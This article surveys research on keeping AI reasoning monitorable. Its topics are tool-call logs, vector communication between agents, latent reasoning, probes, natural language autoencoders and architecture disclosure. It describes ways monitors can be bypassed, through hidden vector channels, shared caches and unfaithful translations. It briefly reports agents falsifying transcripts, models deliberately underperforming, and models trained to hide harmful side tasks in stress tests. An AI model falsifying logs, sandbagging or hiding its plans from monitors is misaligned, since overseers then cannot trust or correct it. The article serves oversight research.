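- Someone can measure how much passes through, and so check that nothing has gone unread.

### Five places to look

The table applies these tests to sampled tokens and four other places. A tool call is a request that a model writes for other software to do something, such as run a command. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps by making such calls.

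| Place | Can the system go round it? | Can a person read it? | Can anyone check the volume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled tokens | In a standard transformer, not with a chain longer than its layers | Usually, because of pre-training | Yes, at about 17 bits per token or less |
| Tool calls | Not if other software carries out every action | Usually, though the purpose may be unclear | Yes, the other software can log them |
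| Messages between agents | Yes, if the agents share files, caches or another channel | While they are text | For text; for vectors, only the raw size |
| Stored memories | Not if nothing else carries over between sessions | While they are text | For text; for vectors, only the raw size |
| Hidden states | All computation uses them, but it can avoid any particular one | Only with tools that can be wrong | Only the raw size |

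Tool calls do best on the first test. Whether a model on a server reasons in words or in vectors, it can't delete a file or send an email by itself, because other software has to act on its output. That software can also keep its own log, which is safer than relying on transcripts that agents can falsify, as some did in the Hugging Face incident.

However, a tool call shows an action but not the plan behind it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report, draws on interviews with 25 experts to assess how oversight might weaken. In a summary of the report, Taylor describes monitoring actions alone as a floor, which works for tasks where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. It works badly for deliberate underperformance.

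Volume matters most when messages are made of vectors instead of text. A message of 1,000 tokens can carry at most about 17,000 bits. A message of 32 vectors, each with 4,096 16-bit numbers, takes up about 2.1 million bits, over 120 times as much. As with the residual stream, much of that space may hold nothing useful, but an overseer has no simple way to find out how much.

### Messages and memories in vectors

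Current AI systems store memories and communicate with one another in text. This is a convention that the transformer doesn't require, since a model can take any vector of the right length as input. Taylor and colleagues expect that future systems might store memories as vectors or keep updating their weights between sessions.

Seddik and Fard (2026), in *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems*, study agents that already exchange vectors. Three models work in sequence. A planner proposes an approach to a question, a refiner revises it, and a solver works out the answer. Each agent takes a fixed number of latent steps, in which a small network converts its last hidden state into its next input. A second small network then converts the resulting hidden states into input for the next agent. When the solver finishes, its vectors go back to the planner for another round. Only the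 solver in the final round writes text.

The three models can come from different developers. One version of the system uses Google's Gemma 3 as planner, Meta's Llama 3.2 as refiner and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as solver, with 3 to 4 billion parameters each. Training adjusts only the network that passes vectors between agents, so existing models can start to communicate in vectors without being retrained.

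Seddik and Fard found that the usual training method, which rewards only the correct final answer, produced poor messages. Vectors for different questions became nearly identical, and they held more information about what the sending agent had read than about what it had concluded. Seddik and Fard therefore added training terms for the messages themselves. One penalises differences between the receiving agent's predictions when it gets the vectors and its predictions when it gets a reference text. Another rewards vectors from which the receiver can reproduce that text.

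Across seven benchmarks, the added terms raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points and at most 7.5. They also made the messages easier to decode into what the sending agent was supposed to say. That is encouraging for oversight, but the improvement relies on reference texts written for each role, which developers may not have for tasks that people can't already do. Agents trained only on final answers produced messages that were harder to decode.

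Vector messages also join the agents' hidden chains. Suppose each model has 30 layers and takes 20 latent steps per turn, over two rounds. Five turns pass before the final solver starts writing, so the hidden chain can contain about 5 × 20 × 30 = 3,000 layer applications. If the same agents exchanged text, any chain longer than 30 layer applications would have to pass through a sampled token.

Opaque serial depth captures this kind of growth but can miss others. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns in a footnote that agents could share parts of their key-value caches and communicate a lot in vectors while adding only a little depth.

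Vector memories are also harder for investigators to rebuild than ordinary caches. Anyone with the weights can rebuild an ordinary cache from the text. To rebuild a vector memory, an investigator would need all the text that contributed to it, possibly from thousands of sessions. If the developer had updated the weights between sessions, the investigator would need every old version of them as well.

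### Whether latent steps are readable, or even needed

If reasoning in vectors followed familiar steps, people might be able to read it almost as they read text. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested this on COCONUT and on CODI, a similar method that trains a model's hidden states to match those of a version that reasons in words. They gave GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model six latent steps each.

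They first checked whether the models needed the latent steps. They cut the latent reasoning short after zero to five steps and compared the answer with the one the model gave after all six. On two sets of logic puzzles, the answer rarely changed even with no latent steps. Models that reasoned in words needed 47–98% of their written reasoning before their answers settled.

The researchers also trained models that could answer immediately, reason in words or reason in vectors, to separate the effect of the steps from that of the training. On the logic puzzles, COCONUT's latent steps gave no advantage over answering immediately, and CODI's latent steps changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. This agrees with the earlier finding that pause tokens did almost as well as COCONUT's vectors on ProsQA.

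The results on school mathematics were less clear. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, all the models needed at least some of their latent steps. But among the four models trained to answer in all three ways, only one gained more than a percentage point from reasoning in vectors instead of answering immediately. All four did better when reasoning in words than in vectors, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

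Dilgren and Wiegreffe then searched the latent steps on the mathematics problems for known solutions. They applied the logit lens to each step's vector and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at ten minutes each and eight sudokus at five minutes each. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 ranked first at three different steps, in that order, matching the results of 10 × 3, 5 × 8 and 30 + 40.

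A search program checked whether every number in a correct solution appeared in the right order in the models' latent steps. It found a complete solution in 65–93% of the problems the models answered correctly and 24–36% of those they got wrong. It found solutions taken from unrelated problems only 2–8% of the time, so it rarely matched by chance. In these searches, the program could also take some numbers from the question itself. Without that allowance, the rate fell to 8–17% for three of the four models, because their latent steps held results but not the numbers used to compute them.

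An overseer usually wouldn't have the correct solution to compare with. For that case, the researchers proposed possible calculations for each latent step and tested them by changing a number in the question. If a step seemed to hold 10 × 3, changing the 3 to a 4 should change its top number to 40. For 93% of the correct answers from COCONUT on GPT-2, they found a solution in which every step passed at least one of three such tests. The figure was 67% when every step had to pass all three.

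The researchers describe their evidence as correlational, since finding a solution in the vectors doesn't prove that the model used it. They also warn that the vectors may resemble written steps because both methods learn from written solutions. If a model learned to reason in vectors during pre-training, its vectors might not resemble written steps.

### Monitoring without a readable trace

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, asked whether monitors could detect a model relying on a hint when its reasoning was in vectors. They added a hint to each question, a sentence in which the user guessed the correct answer. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. The monitor saw only the run with the hint.

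They compared versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model that answered immediately, reasoned in words, or reasoned in vectors using CODI or SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that learns to turn each latent step back into a written one. The original CODI model scored 30.7% on mathematics with the hint and 55.5% without it, so the researchers first fine-tuned all the models to use hints.

The best monitor in most cases was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, applied at the final answer rather than during the reasoning. For models that reasoned in words, monitors that read the text did about as well on mathematics, because the written calculation often revealed that the model had used the hint. Its last result contradicted the final answer in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint, compared with 4% of other cases.

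On mathematics, translating CODI's and SIM-CoT's latent steps into tokens with the logit lens closed the gap with written reasoning. It didn't help on common-sense questions, where SIM-CoT's purpose-built decoder turned every latent step into some version of "People ...".

The next table shows how well the probes worked on types of questions they hadn't seen in training. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random case where the model relied on the hint above a random case where it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

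| Model | New mathematics problems | New common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Reasons in words | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.85 | 0.53 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depends more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasons in words. Their experiment supports this for hints but is weaker evidence about long hidden plans, because the hint was in the prompt and the models needed little or no latent reasoning to use it. A monitor that read only the text of the model that answers immediately still scored 0.87 on the new mathematics problems, so much of the signal was available without written reasoning.

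*When Depth Adds Nothing* (Fatima, ICML 2026) shows how easily a probe can seem to detect hidden reasoning when it doesn't. Fatima used reinforcement learning to train a 2.3-million-parameter looped model on a task whose input leaked information about the reward. Probes trained at every loop detected the behaviour with a perfect score of 1.0.

But probes on the model before reinforcement learning also scored 1.0, as did probes given only the input embedding. A single bit recording whether the input contained a leak scored 0.99. The loops added no information that a monitor couldn't get from the prompt. Fatima recommends that every study of this kind include a probe on the input alone. Ferreira and colleagues' result doesn't have exactly the same weakness, since all their monitored prompts contained a hint, but an input-only probe would still show how much of the score came from the question.

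### Translating hidden states into sentences

Probes can find only what someone has trained them to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's method for translating a hidden state into several sentences of text. Like the Jacobian lens used in the global-workspace study, these autoencoders need no list of behaviours to look for.

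An autoencoder of this kind consists of two language models. The verbaliser V receives a vector h from the residual stream and writes a description. The reconstructor R reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training tries to minimise

average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives the reason for this round trip. Nobody knows what a hidden state really encodes, so nobody can check the description directly.

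Both models start as copies of the model under study. The researchers first train them on Claude-written summaries of the text that led to each vector. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction. The finished autoencoders recovered 60–80% of the variance in the vectors, where always guessing the average vector would score 0%.

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was already treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

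The descriptions also included suspicions that the model didn't write down. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 declined a chance to blackmail an engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the autoencoder described the scenario as seemingly constructed to manipulate the model. Such descriptions appeared more often in tests than in real use and became less common when researchers made the tests more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, and both were about designing evaluations.

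Editing a description can change what the model does. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers replaced the rabbit-related words in the description with mouse-related ones, reconstructed both versions, and added the difference to the model's residual stream. The edit worked about half the time. This is some evidence that the descriptions capture information the model uses.

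However, many individual statements in the descriptions are false. For example, the autoencoder's description of a text about Korean historical records named a specific source the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for general themes, trusting claims that recur over several tokens, and confirming anything important by other means.

### Why a translation carries no guarantee

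*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much the descriptions depend on the summaries used at the start of training. The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B. In one, every starting summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, and reinforcement learning soon removed that ending. In another, Claude wrote deliberately false summaries.

The autoencoder that started from false summaries recovered 68% of the variance, almost as much as the 70% recovered by the one with a normal start. But when Claude Opus 4.8 checked the first autoencoder's claims against the original text, 99.3% were wrong. Even for the normal autoencoder, only 7.6% of claims were correct, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate, with 64% of claims about themes and 24% of claims about details correct, so the exact figures for the first two may not apply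 to larger models.

A good reconstruction may need very little true information. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the latest token correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph, which describes that token, recovered 67% of the variance. False statements could also work as a code if they varied with the text in a way the reconstructor could learn. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such a code in their own autoencoders, because paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

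A standard transformer depends on its own sampled tokens to continue a long calculation, so an error in them can change its answer. But the model under study never reads the autoencoder's description, and would give the same answer if the description were false or missing. A correct answer is therefore no evidence that the description is right.

A developer could try to create that dependence by replacing the original hidden state with the reconstruction, making the text the only way back to the first layer. But this is almost exactly the system that Sheffield and colleagues exclude from their list of readable bottlenecks. The experiment with false summaries suggests they are right, because the text passed on most of the vector's variance even though nearly all of its claims were false.

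A chain of thought can mislead too, as the thyroid experiment showed. But a long calculation must affect the text somewhere, which gives an overseer a starting point. A translation may not provide even that, because the important part may lie in the 20–40% of the variance that the description misses, or in a hidden state that nobody translated. The DiffusionGemma researchers faced a similar limit when they read the vectors between denoising steps.

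### Building in a readable point

Some researchers want to design models so that monitors have something reliable to read. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, propose dividing a model into parts with known specialities. Every token first passes through shared layers called the commander, where some experts specialise in skills such as deception and long-term planning. A router then sends the token to a general module or to one or more specialist modules, for subjects such as virology or hacking. Another set of shared layers, the interpreter, produces the output.

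A monitor would see which parts handled each token. Watts and Sokol think the most important warning sign is a combination, such as heavy use of the virology module together with the experts for deception and planning. The developer could then switch off the specialist module, block certain tool calls or look more closely. Reading these routing choices would take much less computation than having another language model read a chain of thought.

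For this to work, dangerous knowledge must exist only in the labelled parts. Watts and Sokol suggest labelling the training data by subject and limiting how much each example can change the other parts. Developers could check the result by removing the virology module and testing whether the model loses its virology skills but keeps its other abilities.

The choice of module is easy to count and read, but it shows only the subject of the computation, not the plan. It is also not a forced interface. The commander and interpreter process every token and could learn some virology, which the model could then use without the module. A model might also combine harmless skills, such as general chemistry and planning, into a dangerous one. Watts and Sokol acknowledge both problems and add that reinforcement learning could move knowledge out of its compartment. They expect that using the specialist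 module will be easier for a well-trained model than avoiding it.

The design has not yet been tested. The proposal includes five experiments, one of which penalises a model for using a labelled expert to see whether the skill disappears or moves elsewhere. A similar earlier method reduced capability by about 6%, a loss that developers might accept, according to the proposal.

Another option is a hybrid that alternates between latent steps and ordinary text. Ferreira and colleagues suggest exploring such designs, along with reserving some latent steps for information that monitors need. The key-value cache can carry a hidden chain past the stretches of text, so adding them at regular intervals may not limit the chain's length.

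Suppose a 24-layer model takes some latent steps, writes a sentence, then returns to latent reasoning. During the first latent stretch, layer 23 computes a result, which goes into layer 24's cache entry. At the end of the sentence, layer 24 can read that entry and include the result in the top-layer state. The next latent step feeds this state back to layer 1, so the result gets there without passing through any word of the sentence. To make the text a bottleneck, the developer would also have to stop later positions from reading the cache entries of earlier latent steps, which could remove some of the benefit of those steps.

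### Tracking and disclosing the architecture

Outsiders can't judge any of these risks without knowing how a model works. In a proposal published nine days after the first reports about Astra, Redwood Research said companies should report the approximate opaque serial depth of their most capable models, and whether agents communicate in vectors, share vector memories or receive parts of one another's caches.

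The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Redwood Research wants prototypes included partly because a company can abandon a design more easily early in development.

Companies would also share evidence about monitorability, for example every six months, and let outside experts check it and run their own experiments. In the stress tests that Redwood Research outlines, a model does an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one, and monitors try to catch it. Testers would first simply tell the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to hide what it is doing. The training matters because a model that was only prompted might deliberately do badly on the test.

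Each company would also publish a policy covering which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that they are safe enough to monitor, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. Redwood Research also wants companies to reveal roughly how much research effort they put into such architectures, so that debate can begin before a product depends on one.

These rules would have settled part of the dispute over Astra, because OpenAI would have published how it measured depth and compared the result with an open model's instead of GPT-4's. A single number would still leave some things out, as the case of shared caches shows, so Redwood Research also suggests comparing how much a new design improves a model's abilities without a chain of thought with how much it improves them overall.

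Taylor and colleagues identify more than twenty ways oversight could weaken. Their central finding is that current methods depend on conditions that are likely to deteriorate unless someone acts. They make the broader recommendation that developers track the properties their safety claims depend on and forecast whether those properties will last. They also recommend keeping reasoning and memory in text where possible, avoiding training on the most informative signals, and keeping logs detailed enough to reproduce an incident.

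### Objections to relying on disclosure and readable text

The most obvious objection to disclosure is commercial. An architecture can be worth a great deal, and a competitor might infer from even a depth figure which approach is working. Redwood Research accepts that its plan would reveal some intellectual property but argues that the public interest outweighs this. To limit what is revealed, it suggests that outside checkers could interview employees and offer them a confidential way to report false claims, without seeing the architecture themselves. This protects secrets better than full publication, but it works only if employees know the relevant details and are willing to share them.

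A different objection is that chain-of-thought monitoring is too fragile to be worth protecting. Watts and Sokol argue that it must not remain the best source of insight into models, because models can increasingly control what they write and do more without writing. On this view, researchers would do better to develop replacements than to preserve readable text.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agrees that chain-of-thought monitorability is fragile but draws the opposite conclusion, recommending research into it, standards for measuring it, and its use as a metric when companies decide what to build and release. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, add that such monitoring could become more important as companies use AI in higher-stakes settings.

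The case for preserving text is strongest in the near term, because the replacements aren't ready. Taylor and colleagues say that methods for reading a model's internals are a promising backstop but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Developers are starting to use simple probes in products, but more ambitious tools remain experimental. The results on latent reasoning fit that judgement, since most come from models with about a billion parameters or fewer, on tasks that often didn't need the latent steps.

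The two approaches can also be used together. Taylor and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of oversight that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. For example, a log of tool calls doesn't depend on honest reasoning, and a probe doesn't depend on readable text. But if training against one monitor also teaches a model to hide from others, several monitors may give less protection than they would if they failed independently. Taylor lists the question of which methods are likely to fail together among the research he would most like to see.
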